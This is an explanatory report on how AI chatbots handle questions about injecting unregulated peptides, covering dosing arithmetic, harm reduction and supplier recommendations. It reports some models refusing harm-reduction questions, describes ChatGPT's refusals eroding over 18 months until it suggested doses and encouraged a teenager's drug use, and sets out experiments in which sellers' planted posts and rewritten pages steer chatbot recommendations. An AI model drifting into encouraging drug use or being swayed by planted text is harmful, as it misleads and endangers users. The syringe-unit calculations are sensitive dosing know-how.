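Gemini and ChatGPT answered every question. Gemini gave a full list of materials and steps for using a filter, and both directed people to services in Melbourne and two regional towns. The other two models refused the first question, which asked how to use a wheel filter for injecting drugs. That partly explains their low scores, although they also gave thin answers to other questions.

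The low scores are little evidence about DeepSeek's own chatbot, because Choo and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own, larger model, and they used it through another company's service. Both models that refused were therefore built on Llama, so the study may show the caution of one family of models more than a general split in the industry.

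A missing answer and a false one both scored zero, but a false one can do more harm. The DeepSeek model answered that using any filter was "highly discouraged due to significant health risks". Filters reduce those risks, so a person who believed the answer might stop using one. Someone who got a refusal would at least know that they still needed the information.

ChatGPT's high-scoring answer was fluent, sympathetic and mostly right, but it also contained an error that a beginner might not notice. It recommended a 1–2 ml syringe, although many tablets need more liquid than that. Morphine dissolves at about 30 mg per millilitre, so a 100 mg tablet needs more than 3 ml.

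Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models, asked no follow-up questions and wrote the prompts in clearer language than many users would. The two people who scored the answers also knew which model wrote each one. These limits matter more for the ten-point difference between Gemini and ChatGPT than for the difference between 87% and 18%.

The results are more relevant to how a chatbot might help someone measure and inject a peptide than to how it might choose a dose. The researchers could score answers about filters and sore veins against good advice that harm-reduction services have already worked out. They could not write a similar answer key for the right dose of BPC-157 because nobody knows it, and a scoring system that rewarded completeness might penalise a model for saying so.

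ChatGPT and Gemini were willing to explain how to inject crushed prescription tablets more safely. They had no general ban on discussing risky injections, so refusing to discuss peptides at all would have been inconsistent with their answers about crushed tablets, which are at least as dangerous to inject.

All four models are now out of date. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November. OpenAI also changed to safe completions after both teams had collected the chatbots' answers. The newer models may know more and handle sensitive questions better, but neither study tested them.

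### Chatbots built for peptide users

Some people use chatbots made specifically for questions about peptides. PeptidesGPT's *Disclaimer* (2026) describes one such service as educational and states that nothing on it constitutes "a treatment or protocol recommendation", but the next section lists "protocol recommendations" among the outputs that users should not treat as medical advice.

The rest of the disclaimer puts nearly all the risk on the user. PeptidesGPT does not guarantee that its answers are accurate or suitable for the person asking, and it accepts no responsibility for harm. It may mention vendors, but it says that this is not an endorsement and that they do not pay it unless it states otherwise. Like the research-use label, the disclaimer disavows the purpose for which many people are likely to use the product. It may help the operator in a dispute, but it does not help the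 user tell whether a dose has been tested or just copied.

The influencer Hunter Williams built a chatbot from everything he had published, and reported on the first 100,000 questions users asked it in his newsletter, Hunter's Health Hacks. The most common, asked about 6,000 times, was how much water to add to a vial and how many units to draw. Users asked how much to take nearly 5,000 times, where to inject about 3,400 times, how often to take the product around 3,200 times, and how long to continue before a break about 2,400 times.

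These figures help show how many people want to be told a dose and how many only want help measuring one, which the Sunlight survey left unclear. Questions about amount, frequency and duration add up to about 10,600, well above the 6,000 about mixing and measuring. This casts doubt on Williams's conclusion that his readers already know what they want to take and struggle mainly with the practical steps. The counts are approximate, come from one influencer's followers and include some questions about other products, but they still suggest that many people want a chatbot to choose the regimen as well as do the arithmetic.

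Williams noticed that people were sharing blood results and whole regimens because they had nobody else to check them. He sensibly changed the chatbot to ask about the user's goal before answering and to refer harder questions back to laboratory tests. After many users complained that doctors had dismissed them, he also made it explain mixing and dosing more clearly and lecture less. But the chatbot is trained on Williams's own writing, so if he has recommended a poor dose, it is likely to repeat it to someone who came to have that dose checked.

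Williams uses the same newsletter to promote his own support group, so he has an interest in keeping readers engaged, though the newsletter does not show that he sells peptides. An operator who did sell them would have a stronger conflict of interest, because an honest answer about BPC-157 would often be that the buyer might do better to wait, and the seller would lose a sale each time a customer took that advice. The seller could also adjust the chatbot to favour answers that led to purchases, without telling it to lie. Users would find this hard to detect because they would see only their own conversations.

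If a vendor's chatbot explained how to inject a product labelled "not for human consumption", the FDA could use the conversations as evidence that the vendor intended the product for human use. A careful vendor might therefore have its chatbot refuse every dosing question, and customers could easily mistake this legal precaution for concern about their health.

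## Does answering a dosing question reduce harm?

Helping people measure a dose probably prevents some serious mistakes, because people who draw a drug from a vial can get the amount wrong by a factor of ten or more. Helping them choose a dose is much harder to defend when nobody has established one. No published trial appears to have compared peptide users who got such help from a chatbot with users who did not, so both judgements are based on evidence from other drugs and on how the mistakes happen.

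### Choosing an amount and measuring it

Choosing a dose requires human data, which decades of trials have provided for insulin and the GLP-1 drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *From mice to 'gym rats'* (2026) contrasts these drugs with MOTS-c, a peptide that seems to mimic the effects of exercise in mice. There are no human trials from which to work out a dose of MOTS-c, and Pinchas Cohen, whose laboratory at the University of Southern California identified it, was alarmed to learn that people were injecting it.

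BPC-157 has no established dose, and deciding how often to inject it and when to stop also requires human data. The cell biologist Paul Knoepfler told NPR that a substance can help at one dose but do nothing or cause harm at another, and that he often sees "no apparent rhyme or reason" in the doses people take.

Once someone has chosen a dose, working out how much to measure takes only arithmetic. The calculation is the same for an approved drug and an untested one, and a chatbot can do it without judging whether anyone should inject that dose.

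People often ask a chatbot to choose a dose and do the arithmetic in the same request. One user, who described AI as "like having a doctor in your phone", told Madden-Smith that she had told a chatbot she had a 20 mg vial and some sterile water, and asked it to "write me up a protocol". She gave the weight of drug in the vial but not the volume of water or the amount she wanted to take, so she left the chatbot to choose her dose and schedule as well as do the arithmetic.

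### "Ten what?"

Timothy Piatkowski, the Queensland researcher who has tested enhancement drugs, also teaches people to use them more safely. He told Madden-Smith that people bring him a vial and say they were told to use ten, "but ten what?"

Suppose the vial holds 10 mg of an unnamed compound and the user adds 2 mL of liquid. These numbers are for easy arithmetic and are not a dose of any real compound.

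- The concentration is 10 mg ÷ 2 mL = 5 mg/mL.
- A U-100 insulin syringe has 100 units to the millilitre, so one unit is 0.01 mL.
- One unit therefore holds 5 mg/mL × 0.01 mL = 0.05 mg, or 50 micrograms (µg).

The units marked on a syringe measure volume, so "take ten units" could mean very different amounts of drug depending on the concentration.

| Meaning of "ten" | Amount of drug | Volume to draw |
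|---|---|---|
| Ten units | 500 µg | 0.1 mL |
| Ten milligrams | 10,000 µg, the whole vial | 2 mL |
| Ten micrograms | 10 µg, a fiftieth of 500 µg | 0.002 mL, a fifth of one unit |

The largest amount is 1,000 times the smallest. A careful beginner might notice that either extreme was wrong, because 2 mL would fill a 1 mL syringe twice and a fifth of a unit is too small to measure. A tenfold mistake, such as drawing 1 mL instead of 0.1 mL, is harder to notice because the wrong amount still fits in the syringe.

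The amount of liquid matters just as much. With 1 mL instead of 2 mL, each unit holds 100 µg, so ten units contain 1,000 µg, although the syringe looks the same. Azeem Anjum, a New Jersey nurse who takes peptides, says in WHYY's *The rise of peptides* that some people add extra water to make the injection burn less. With 3 mL, ten units would hold only about 333 µg. A friend's advice to take ten units is useless unless the friend used the same size of vial and the same amount of water.

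Syringe markings also differ. Each unit on a U-40 syringe, used mainly to give insulin to animals, is 0.025 mL, so ten units hold 2.5 times as much as on a U-100 syringe. A chatbot should ask about the vial, the liquid and the syringe before calculating, and say that the result assumes the label is accurate, which it may not be.

An AI system should also check whether the request makes sense. If a user asks how to measure 500 mg from a 10 mg vial, she has probably confused milligrams with micrograms, because 500 mg would take 50 vials. Pointing this out doesn't require knowing the right dose. Answering "Is 500 µg too much?" does, and nobody knows the right dose of an untested compound.

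### What goes wrong with semaglutide

The best evidence on measuring mistakes comes from compounded semaglutide, which many patients draw from a vial. In July 2024 the FDA warned that some people had taken up to 20 times the intended dose and that some had needed hospital treatment (Kindelan, 2024, *Some people are overdosing on semaglutide, FDA warns*). Patients had measured doses wrongly and health professionals had miscalculated them, so even a prescription from a clinic does not guarantee that the dose was calculated correctly.

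Approved semaglutide comes in pens dosed in milligrams. Medical Brief reports that compounded vials vary in strength, sometimes within the same pharmacy, and quotes the FDA's concern about confusion between "millilitres, milligrams and 'units'". *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Cases Reported to United States Poison Centers, 2017–2022* lists this confusion as a possible cause of 10- to 20-fold overdoses. In WTOP's *Accidental GLP-1 Overdose* (2026), the obesity physician Ivania Rizo describes patients misreading the syringe, mixing up milligrams and units, or drawing the wrong volume.

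According to HealthDay's *GLP-1 weight loss boom linked to surge in poison control calls* (2026), US poison centres recorded about 1,000 to 1,500 cases a year involving GLP-1 drugs before the FDA approved semaglutide for obesity in mid-2021, and more than 8,000 in 2023. Most were accidental dosing errors. Far more people were taking the drugs by 2023, so the rise does not show that each user had become more likely to make a mistake.

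Correct arithmetic would not prevent all of these errors. The University of Texas at San Antonio stresses in its account of the same research that semaglutide is a weekly injection. Someone who measures each dose perfectly but injects it every day will take seven times the intended amount. A chatbot can catch that mistake because semaglutide has an approved schedule, but BPC-157 has no such schedule to check against.

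An established dose also helps doctors after a dosing mistake. *Angioedema After Accidental Semaglutide Dosing Error* describes a patient who injected 2 mg of compounded semaglutide, ten times the intended amount, and developed swelling beneath the skin. Because the approved weekly dose for weight loss goes up to 2.4 mg, the doctors thought the overdose was less likely to be the cause and considered an impurity or another ingredient. They could not have made this comparison with BPC-157, which has no approved maximum dose.

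### Twenty people and a mannequin

In a study published in *Public Health Reports* in 2026, C. Michael White, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Connecticut, and his colleagues tested whether people could prepare and inject a peptide without a pharmacist's help. UConn School of Pharmacy's *Recent publications* lists the study under Ava Sedensky's name.

White describes the experiment in an article republished by NDTV. The researchers recruited ten students aged about 20 and ten adults in their 60s, and gave each a vial of semaglutide powder. Participants had to dissolve the powder, draw it into a syringe and inject it into a mannequin's arm or belly. Before starting, they could look up anything online or ask an AI system, and take notes.

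On average, participants in both groups did fewer than half the steps correctly. Many struggled to work out how much liquid to add and how much to draw up. Some picked liquid that was expired, cloudy or contained particles. Many didn't sterilise the vial or the skin, several couldn't remove large air bubbles, and some injected into muscle instead of fat. Half had trouble using the needle's safety features or disposing of the needle. A chatbot that supplied only the correct number of units would have prevented few of these mistakes.

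After their research, most participants in both groups said they were somewhat confident that they could do the injection competently. The older adults became less confident once they had tried it. The students remained somewhat confident that they would get it right next time, even though they had got no more than half the steps right. If peptide users are like these students, a person's confidence is a poor reason for a chatbot to skip the basics.

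The study cannot show whether AI helped or hurt, because everyone was free to use it. Without any research, participants might have got only a quarter of the steps right, or they might have done just as well. Comparing the people who chose AI with those who searched the web would not show this either, since less experienced people might have been more likely to ask a chatbot. A better test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot, a printed guide or nothing, then have assessors score each person without knowing which help that person had received.

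It would also have to give more weight to more dangerous mistakes. Forgetting to wipe the vial and drawing ten times the intended dose each count as one wrong step, but they do not carry the same risk.

White acknowledges that the study was small, included only people from the north-eastern United States and tested one peptide. He expects the results to apply to other peptides, partly because patients make similar mistakes with insulin. That is reasonable for handling and measuring. But the researchers could judge people's choice of dose only because semaglutide has a correct one. A repeat of the study with BPC-157 would have no correct dose for comparison.

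### Helping people who will inject anyway

Harm reduction means lowering the risks of an activity without requiring the person to stop. Piatkowski used BPC-157 himself years ago and now works with a helpline for people who take enhancement drugs. He told Madden-Smith that when a 19-year-old says he is injecting peptides, doctors usually tell him to stop, and the conversation ends there. Piatkowski would rather clinicians check the patient's blood and heart and keep him coming back.

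Emily Hughes of the NZ Drug Foundation argues that shame keeps people from seeking help when something goes wrong. The foundation rarely heard from the public about peptides at the start of 2025 but now gets questions every day. Its staff teach people not to share or reuse needles, partly because a needle gets blunter and tears more tissue each time it goes through the skin.

A chatbot could give safety advice without approving of the injection. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *What's the hype with peptides and are they safe?* (2026) takes this approach, strongly advising against injecting unregulated peptides but telling people who will do it anyway where to get clean needles and have the contents checked.

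Hughes and Piatkowski's argument supports giving practical help to people who inject, but they are not arguing that a chatbot should do their job. Whether a chatbot can give that help safely is a separate question. Hughes warns that AI takes information about poorly studied peptides from TikTok and Reddit, which don't account for an individual's own risks.

### Evidence from steroid and needle services

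Services for people who inject steroids are a closer comparison than services for heroin users, because many steroid and peptide users want to change their bodies and follow a planned regimen. Piatkowski, Nagata and Nielsen (2026), in *What anabolic–androgenic steroids reveal about the limits of current harm reduction models*, report that about 20% of people in Australian studies of steroid injecting had experienced an abscess or other infection at the injection site, and that 36% in British data had an injection-related infection within a year. An earlier paper from Piatkowski's group gives 36% as the share of British steroid users with "adverse symptoms", a broader category, so the infection figure may be too high.

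Peptide users may have fewer infections than steroid users, because they usually inject a small amount of water-based liquid under the skin, whereas steroid users often inject oil deep into a muscle. But some causes of infection are common to both groups. In the Australian and British studies, roughly 14–29% of participants reported unsafe practices such as sharing multi-use vials or reusing needles. Instructions on clean injecting address these practices and don't require knowing what the drug does.

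Needle services give people sterile equipment and have saved many lives, mostly by preventing HIV and other infections spread by shared needles among people who inject opioids or stimulants. This is weaker evidence that AI advice would reduce harm, because a chatbot can explain why to use a new needle but can't supply one. HIV was also uncommon in an Australian group of 156 steroid users, of whom 1% had it and 9% had hepatitis C. Few needle services give advice tailored to injecting steroids, so even the closest comparison doesn't offer a tested model for AI to copy.

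In *Co-producing a peer-led health conversation tool for the health services workforce*, Piatkowski, Weith and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 steroid users and worked with six experienced peers, including Piatkowski, to write a guided conversation for health workers. It covers the person's experience, safe injecting, health checks and how they use the drugs. Participants wanted a trustworthy source of practical information, and one described a shoulder so red and swollen that he wondered whether it was infected. The study shows what users want and would probably listen to, but it did not measure whether the conversation prevents infections or changes how much people take.

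Drug-checking research provides slightly more evidence. In a Zurich pilot, more than half of 71 steroid samples were not what they were supposed to be, and clients were very satisfied with the service. Both this and the caution that users reported after the Queensland trial suggest that people will use information about risk, but fewer hospital visits would be stronger evidence.

Steroid services can also advise people on dose, because doctors prescribe testosterone and know its normal range. Non-medical users may take more than seven times the top of that range, so Piatkowski and colleagues can recommend moving closer to medical doses. Services cannot give equivalent advice about BPC-157.

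"Start low, go slow" is common advice for other drugs, but it helps most when people can feel that they have taken too much. Piatkowski and colleagues say it fits steroids poorly because users plan long courses in advance and the harm builds up over years. It may fit BPC-157 no better. If the peptide did speed up an undetected cancer, the user would feel nothing at first, and weeks without side effects would falsely reassure them.

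### Encouragement and false precision

Practical help can also lead more people to start using peptides. Piatkowski says that the ability of social media and AI to "hand hold" users has made peptides more popular and accessible. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but he provides this kind of help himself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its downsides.

Whether answering reduces total harm depends on how much it lowers each user's risk and how many more people it leads to inject. If a chatbot's instructions cut the average user's risk by 20% but led 25% more people to inject, total harm would stay the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect for peptides. Instructions probably encourage injection less when the person has already bought the vial and chosen an amount, and more when someone who is only curious receives steps that are easy to follow.

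False precision is a danger even for people already committed to using a peptide. A reply that recommends an exact number of micrograms, twice a day for a fixed number of weeks, looks as if it came from dose-finding research. No such research exists for BPC-157, and the chatbot may have averaged what people write on forums. Correctly converting that guess into syringe units can make the problem worse, because the result looks even more exact.

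People may find it hard to spot a dangerous answer. In 2024, Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health and her colleagues had clinicians assess AI replies to questions from Reddit forums about addiction and recovery. The clinicians often rated the replies highly, according to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, but some contained dangerous advice, such as endorsing withdrawal at home for someone who needed medical supervision and could die without it.

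### Sam Nelson and the long conversation

A chatbot can also become less cautious over time. In November 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, would get him high. He wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose and had found little information. ChatGPT refused to advise him and suggested he consult a health professional.

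According to Filter, Nelson used ChatGPT over the next 18 months for homework, computer problems and conversations about anxiety and depression, and he kept asking about drugs. ChatGPT's refusals became less firm, and it began to suggest doses and encourage his drug use. It once advised him to take twice as much cough syrup next time for stronger hallucinations. Filter's account draws on reporting by the news site SFGate, which had obtained the chat logs from Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott.

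In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his drug use, and they agreed on a treatment plan at a clinic. The next day she found him dead in his bedroom. He had overdosed on a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom that he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier.

The account does not establish that ChatGPT caused his death. Whether it did depends largely on what it told him in that last conversation, which Filter does not quote. But OpenAI's rules were supposed to prevent the earlier encouragement, and the logs show they did not.

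Both sides of the argument about refusals can cite this case. A teenager who said he was trying not to overdose got no safety information from the first reply, and he came back. The later replies were worse, because they gave him the doses he wanted, along with approval. A firm answer about why the drugs were dangerous, what not to combine and when to call for help might have served him better both times, though nobody can know whether he would have followed it.

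A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which may help explain the change. Once it has complied with several requests and adopted the user's tone, complying again fits the pattern. Some products also carry information from one conversation to the next. The models Nelson used are out of date, and a single case can't show how often current ones behave this way.

Alcohol and Xanax together can stop someone's breathing within hours. BPC-157 is not known to do that, but a conversation about it could drift in the same way as one about those drugs. A user might start by asking for a conversion, return every few days with another, and eventually ask whether he should take more because nothing has happened. Each request seems only slightly different from the last. The chatbot has to detect that the user has moved from measuring a dose to choosing one, even if it has helped him 20 times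 before.

### Chatbots with a narrower job

Some harm-reduction organisations have built chatbots with stricter limits. Drugbot, from the British charity Cranstoun and the technology company Substancy, uses a selected set of sources to answer questions. Its developers tested it with more than 20,000 messages, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* Filter reports that Drugbot avoids questions about buying drugs, does not recommend medicines, and directs people to human help if they mention a wound or are injecting for the first time.

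In *Curated, Not Scraped*, Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano argue that general chatbots are unsuitable for drug advice because they turn an unchecked mixture of guidance, myths and marketing into a calm, authoritative answer. Both work for Substancy, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is still strong for wound care and clean injecting, where experts can select good advice in advance. It doesn't help someone asking for a dose of BPC-157, because a well-chosen library would not contain one.

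These services can reach people who avoid clinics. Toxibot, an Argentinian service on WhatsApp, had about 30,000 users in its first year. That is evidence of demand, but showing that those users came to less harm would take a different study. Toxibot's operators warn that they do not control the replies from its AI component.

### Four replies to someone who already has a vial

Suppose an adult has a 10 mg vial of an untested peptide, 2 mL of sterile water and a U-100 syringe. A friend has told him to "take ten", and he asks a chatbot how to do it. He has no symptoms and plans to inject tonight.

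| Reply | What it could prevent | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Bad advice from the chatbot, or the impression that it approves | He guesses what "ten" means, or asks a stranger |
| Warning only | An injection, if learning about the missing trials changes his mind | If he goes ahead, he may still take 20 times what his friend meant |
| Arithmetic with safety advice | A mix-up of units, some infections, and delay in getting help | He treats the calculation as approval, or trusts an inaccurate label |
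| Full protocol | The same measuring mistakes, and perhaps a more extreme regimen from a forum | He follows an invented dose and schedule as though they were medical advice |

Refusing makes most sense when the chatbot is likely to get the answer badly wrong, which is less likely here because the calculation is simple and the user can check each step. A refusal also doesn't tell him that nobody has established a dose for the drug in his vial, which is the information most likely to make him stop.

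The warning gives him that information, and it may be enough. ECRI's *Patients Using Wellness Peptides Have No Reliable Information* (2026), a statement from a patient-safety organisation, recommends using only FDA-approved products and talking to a clinician before considering any peptide. That is sound advice for someone who hasn't bought anything, but a reply that offers nothing more doesn't clear up the ambiguity in "ten" for a man already holding a syringe.

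The best argument for giving users a full dosing protocol is that they will otherwise copy one from Reddit, and a chatbot could at least suggest something cautious. A lower dose usually means less exposure to both the drug and any contaminants. But the chatbot would still be making up the dose, the schedule and the length of the course, and users would have more reason to trust its protocol than a stranger's post. The argument is stronger for retatrutide, because its trials show how side effects change with the dose. A chatbot can explain those results without writing a personal schedule for a vial of uncertain strength.

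A reply that combines the arithmetic with safety advice seems best for this man. It should begin by saying that no trial supports any amount and that not injecting is safer. It should then explain that "ten" could mean amounts that differ by a factor of a thousand, and that ten units from his vial would be 500 µg if the label is right. It should present this as a conversion of what his friend may have meant, not as a recommendation. It should also tell him to use new sterile equipment, throw away cloudy liquid, never share a needle or vial, and call emergency services if his face swells or he has trouble breathing. A local needle service could show him injection technique in person, which White's results suggest he would need.

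By making the arithmetic clear, the chatbot may have helped him go ahead with an injection he would otherwise have given up on. But confusion is an unreliable safeguard, because people who misunderstand a dose often inject anyway, as happened in the semaglutide overdoses.

The reply should depend on his circumstances. If he hadn't yet bought the vial, the chatbot should focus on the evidence and leave out the conversion. If he were 16, it should try to involve a parent or another trusted adult, and not help him prepare the injection. If he returned in two weeks to say that 10 units had done nothing and ask whether to try 20, the chatbot could tell him that 20 units is 1,000 µg, but it would have no better basis than before for saying whether he should take it.

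## Should an AI help someone find a supplier?

An AI system should not pick a grey-market seller for anyone, mainly because it can't tell whether a seller is good or just well advertised. Some peptide companies write posts and build websites for chatbots to read, so a chatbot's recommendation may be the seller's own marketing. But if the AI refuses to discuss suppliers at all, the buyer turns to search results that the same sellers have shaped. It can instead decline to name a seller and still explain certificates, point out signs of fraud and describe lawful ways to get treatment.

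### Four requests

| Request | Example | What the answer adds to a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Name a vendor | "Where should I order BPC-157?" | Somewhere to pay, which may be all the person lacked |
| Compare vendors | "Which of these two sites is safer?" | A choice between sellers the person has already found, or a reason to reject both |
| Explain a certificate | "What does '99% pure' leave out?" | Very little; the answer may even put the person off |
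| Find a lawful route | "Is there a retatrutide trial I could join?" | Nothing, and it may replace the purchase |

A chatbot that answers "yes" to "Is this certificate genuine?" has endorsed the seller, even though the question sounds like a request for an explanation. The chatbot can explain which tests a certificate covers, but it can't check that the document belongs to the vial the buyer receives. McMaster University's article argues that relying on outside certificates is an admission that the normal quality controls are missing.

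### From a planted post to a sale

The Reddit community r/biohackers has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, though members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads (PPC Land, 2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators acted because companies selling these products had been posting covertly in the hope that chatbots would repeat their posts.

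One moderator described how such a campaign works. An agency identifies the kinds of thread that chatbots tend to cite, then posts a vague question that almost everyone on the forum will want to answer, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Once the thread is busy, other accounts mention the client's brand in the replies, in "the exact right places". These accounts look genuine because they have a history of posts on unrelated subjects. Some belong to real people whom the brand pays.

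When someone later asks a chatbot about peptides, it may find the thread through a web search and read it before answering. Posts can also reach a model through its training data, since Google and OpenAI both have licensing deals with Reddit. The chatbot then condenses the thread into a few confident sentences. A person reading the thread might notice that the most enthusiastic replies sound alike, or click on a username and find an odd posting history. The summary usually omits those clues, so five accounts run by one agency can become "many users report good results with" a particular brand, which the buyer then looks up and orders.

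The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. Reddit told 404 Media that it uses human review and automated tools to remove such content. The moderators said they mostly rely on recognising patterns and worry about punishing innocent members. Their ban also leaves older threads in place, where chatbots can still find them.

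A false claim can spread quickly when few other pages cover the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes writing on his little-read personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Futurism reports that Claude was not fooled. False claims about a newly fashionable peptide may spread just as easily, because sellers have often written most of what is online about it.

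### What chatbots cite about peptides

In September 2026 the public-relations agency 5WPR asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 48 questions about peptides and weight loss, three times each. Its *Peptides AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026) found that a single commercial website was cited in 32.8% of the answers that cited any source, compared with 18.7% for the FDA's site and 11.7% for Reddit. Planted Reddit posts may therefore matter less than pages that companies publish openly.

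An agency found one peptide company in 36 of ChatGPT's 128 answers and in none of Claude's 142. The company also appeared in four of the 12 answers to "does BPC-157 actually work", although that question doesn't ask for a seller. Some answers may have named the company to warn against it, and the agency did not record which ones were recommendations. Its counting was also rough, since the fifth most visible "brand" in its table is "Overview", which was probably a heading and appeared only in Gemini's answers. The agency sells help with appearing in AI answers, so it gains if peptide companies worry about their ranking.

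### One person's search for a seller

In August 2026 the blogger Stanley described trying to buy grey-market peptides. He began with a popular vendor whose site had low prices, claims of laboratory testing and a page of good reviews. The page looked like the review site Trustpilot, but it was on the vendor's own website, and the vendor had no Trustpilot page. Stanley concluded that AI had written the reviews.

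He then found a forum that listed "verified" vendors, and asked Claude to examine it. Every thread had five posts. Claude found that 985 threads were dated before the forum's web address was registered, and that a tenth of the posts were older than the accounts that posted them. Every page linked to a supposedly independent testing company. Its web address and the forum's were registered 13 minutes apart through the same registrar. The forum also charged vendors to be featured.

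A file on the site explicitly welcomed the programs that AI companies use to collect text. Stanley took this as a sign that the forum's real audience was chatbots. This is one person's experience, and he relied partly on AI-detection software, which can be wrong. He also didn't show that any chatbot had recommended a vendor because of the forum. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the impossible dates.

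Common advice on spotting a bad seller would not have helped Stanley much. A clinic doctor quoted by the Los Angeles Times lists four warning signs: cryptocurrency-only payment, an address that doesn't exist, missing test documents and very low prices. Stanley's first vendor took credit cards and advertised its tests, so only the prices would have looked suspicious.

### How easily does planted text change a recommendation?

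No published experiment appears to have tested whether peptide sellers can sway an AI's recommendations by rewriting their web pages, but several have tested this with other products. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 600 shopping requests for items such as baby monitors and office chairs, along with a shortlist of products and web pages about them. For each request, they chose poorly matched products and rewrote one page, presented as the seller's, to promote one of them. Some rewrites left out a drawback, and others made the seller's page look like an independent buyer's guide. The researchers then measured how often the promoted product reached the model's top three.

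| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page | Misleading page, but the model checks claims first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, went from 4.6% to 72.6%. The most effective defence, shown in the last column, made the model compare important claims with supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking the products. Asking it only to give reasons and cite sources was unreliable, and with Qwen the poor match reached the top three more often, in 85.8% of cases. A buyer who sees a citation beside a seller's name therefore shouldn't assume that the chatbot checked the claim.

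In these tests, every page except the rewritten one stayed truthful, so a careful model could notice the contradiction. Someone asking about a peptide may get an answer based on several pages that sellers control, and comparing those pages might not reveal any contradiction. But Wen and colleagues gave the misleading page directly to the model, whereas a real seller must first get a chatbot's search tool to find it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI search removes ordinary search-engine spam but remains vulnerable to text aimed at the model.

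*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of commercial AI systems, gives a reason to doubt that sellers can do this easily. It found that rewriting a page barely changed its ranking and that a known brand name mattered more. This may be consistent with Wen and colleagues' tests, where a truthful rewrite also had almost no effect on Gemma, which suggests that the false or missing information did the damage. Invented authority seems to help too. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that made-up clinical trials and dermatologists' endorsements worked well in promoting fictional brands. Peptide sellers can easily make similar claims, and few buyers will look up the trials.

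Even a modest advantage for some sellers would distort a chatbot's recommendations. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), products with persuasive text written to influence the model reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without it. If one peptide seller in ten used such text with the same success, those sellers would receive about 27% of the recommendations (0.1 × 57 / (0.1 × 57 + 0.9 × 17)). This estimate is rough because sellers compete for the same three places. The chatbot would be favouring these sellers for their marketing, which is not evidence of what is in the vial, though their vials might be perfectly good.

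### Live chatbots and bad shops

Current chatbots sometimes recommend risky websites to ordinary shoppers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a company called Podqi asked chatbots about some 151 brands, with questions such as which websites were best for buying them. Risky sites, including impostors and sellers of knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it.

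The closest test for medicines dates from 2023, when Ashraf, Mackey and Fittler asked Bing Chat and Google's experimental AI search where to buy well-known medicines online (*Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration*). They checked the suggested websites against two databases of online pharmacies. Illegal sellers made up 24 of Bing's 126 suggestions (19%) and 18 of Google's 136 (13%). Both products have since changed, so these rates describe only the 2023 versions.

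Both tests involved products with legitimate sellers, so a company could reduce these errors by having its chatbot check suggestions against a list of genuine shops or licensed pharmacies. No such list can exist for vials of BPC-157 sold as a research chemical, because nobody can lawfully sell them for injection.

### "He'll buy it anyway"

The case for naming a supplier starts with a buyer who has already decided to order. The AI can't prevent the purchase, but it might steer him away from a seller whose vials contain the wrong drug. Mendias and Awan's survey of test results showed that sellers do differ. If the AI refuses to help him choose, he could end up with a worse vial and still inject just as often.

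This argument works only if the AI can tell which seller is better, or can at least judge more reliably than the buyer alone. To do that, it would need recent tests of vials bought without the seller knowing they would be tested, and those tests would have to cover more than purity. It will mostly find certificates, reviews and forum posts instead. Public test databases are better, but sellers may have chosen the samples.

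Buyers sometimes have better information than a chatbot does. In WKNO's *People are buying unregulated, injectable peptides from Chinese factories. Are they safe?* (2026), the journalist Ezra Marcus said that enthusiasts buy repeatedly from the same person, compare effects and have vials tested independently, which is a real, if informal, quality check. But Marcus found his own supplier through a Chinese factory's sales representative in the enthusiasts' chat group. A chatbot reading messages from such a group would have trouble telling customers from sales staff. A customer who says a vial worked also knows little about whether it was sterile.

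An AI is more useful for ruling sellers out than for choosing one. Impossible dates or an imitation review page are good evidence that something is wrong, but a clean-looking site is only weak evidence that the product is sound. Claude helped Stanley because he asked it to investigate a site. If he had asked which vendor to use, Claude might have drawn its answer from the same forum. So if someone already has a seller in mind, a chatbot can reasonably list the warning signs it finds, as long as it adds that finding none doesn't make the vial safe. Some buyers will still take that as approval, and others will move on to the next seller.

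### Selling, credibility and silence

Opponents of naming suppliers argue that it helps an unlawful sale happen. The buyer usually commits no offence, but the seller does, and the AI would be sending him customers. This objection is stronger against naming a vendor than against explaining a certificate, which doesn't direct buyers to a seller.

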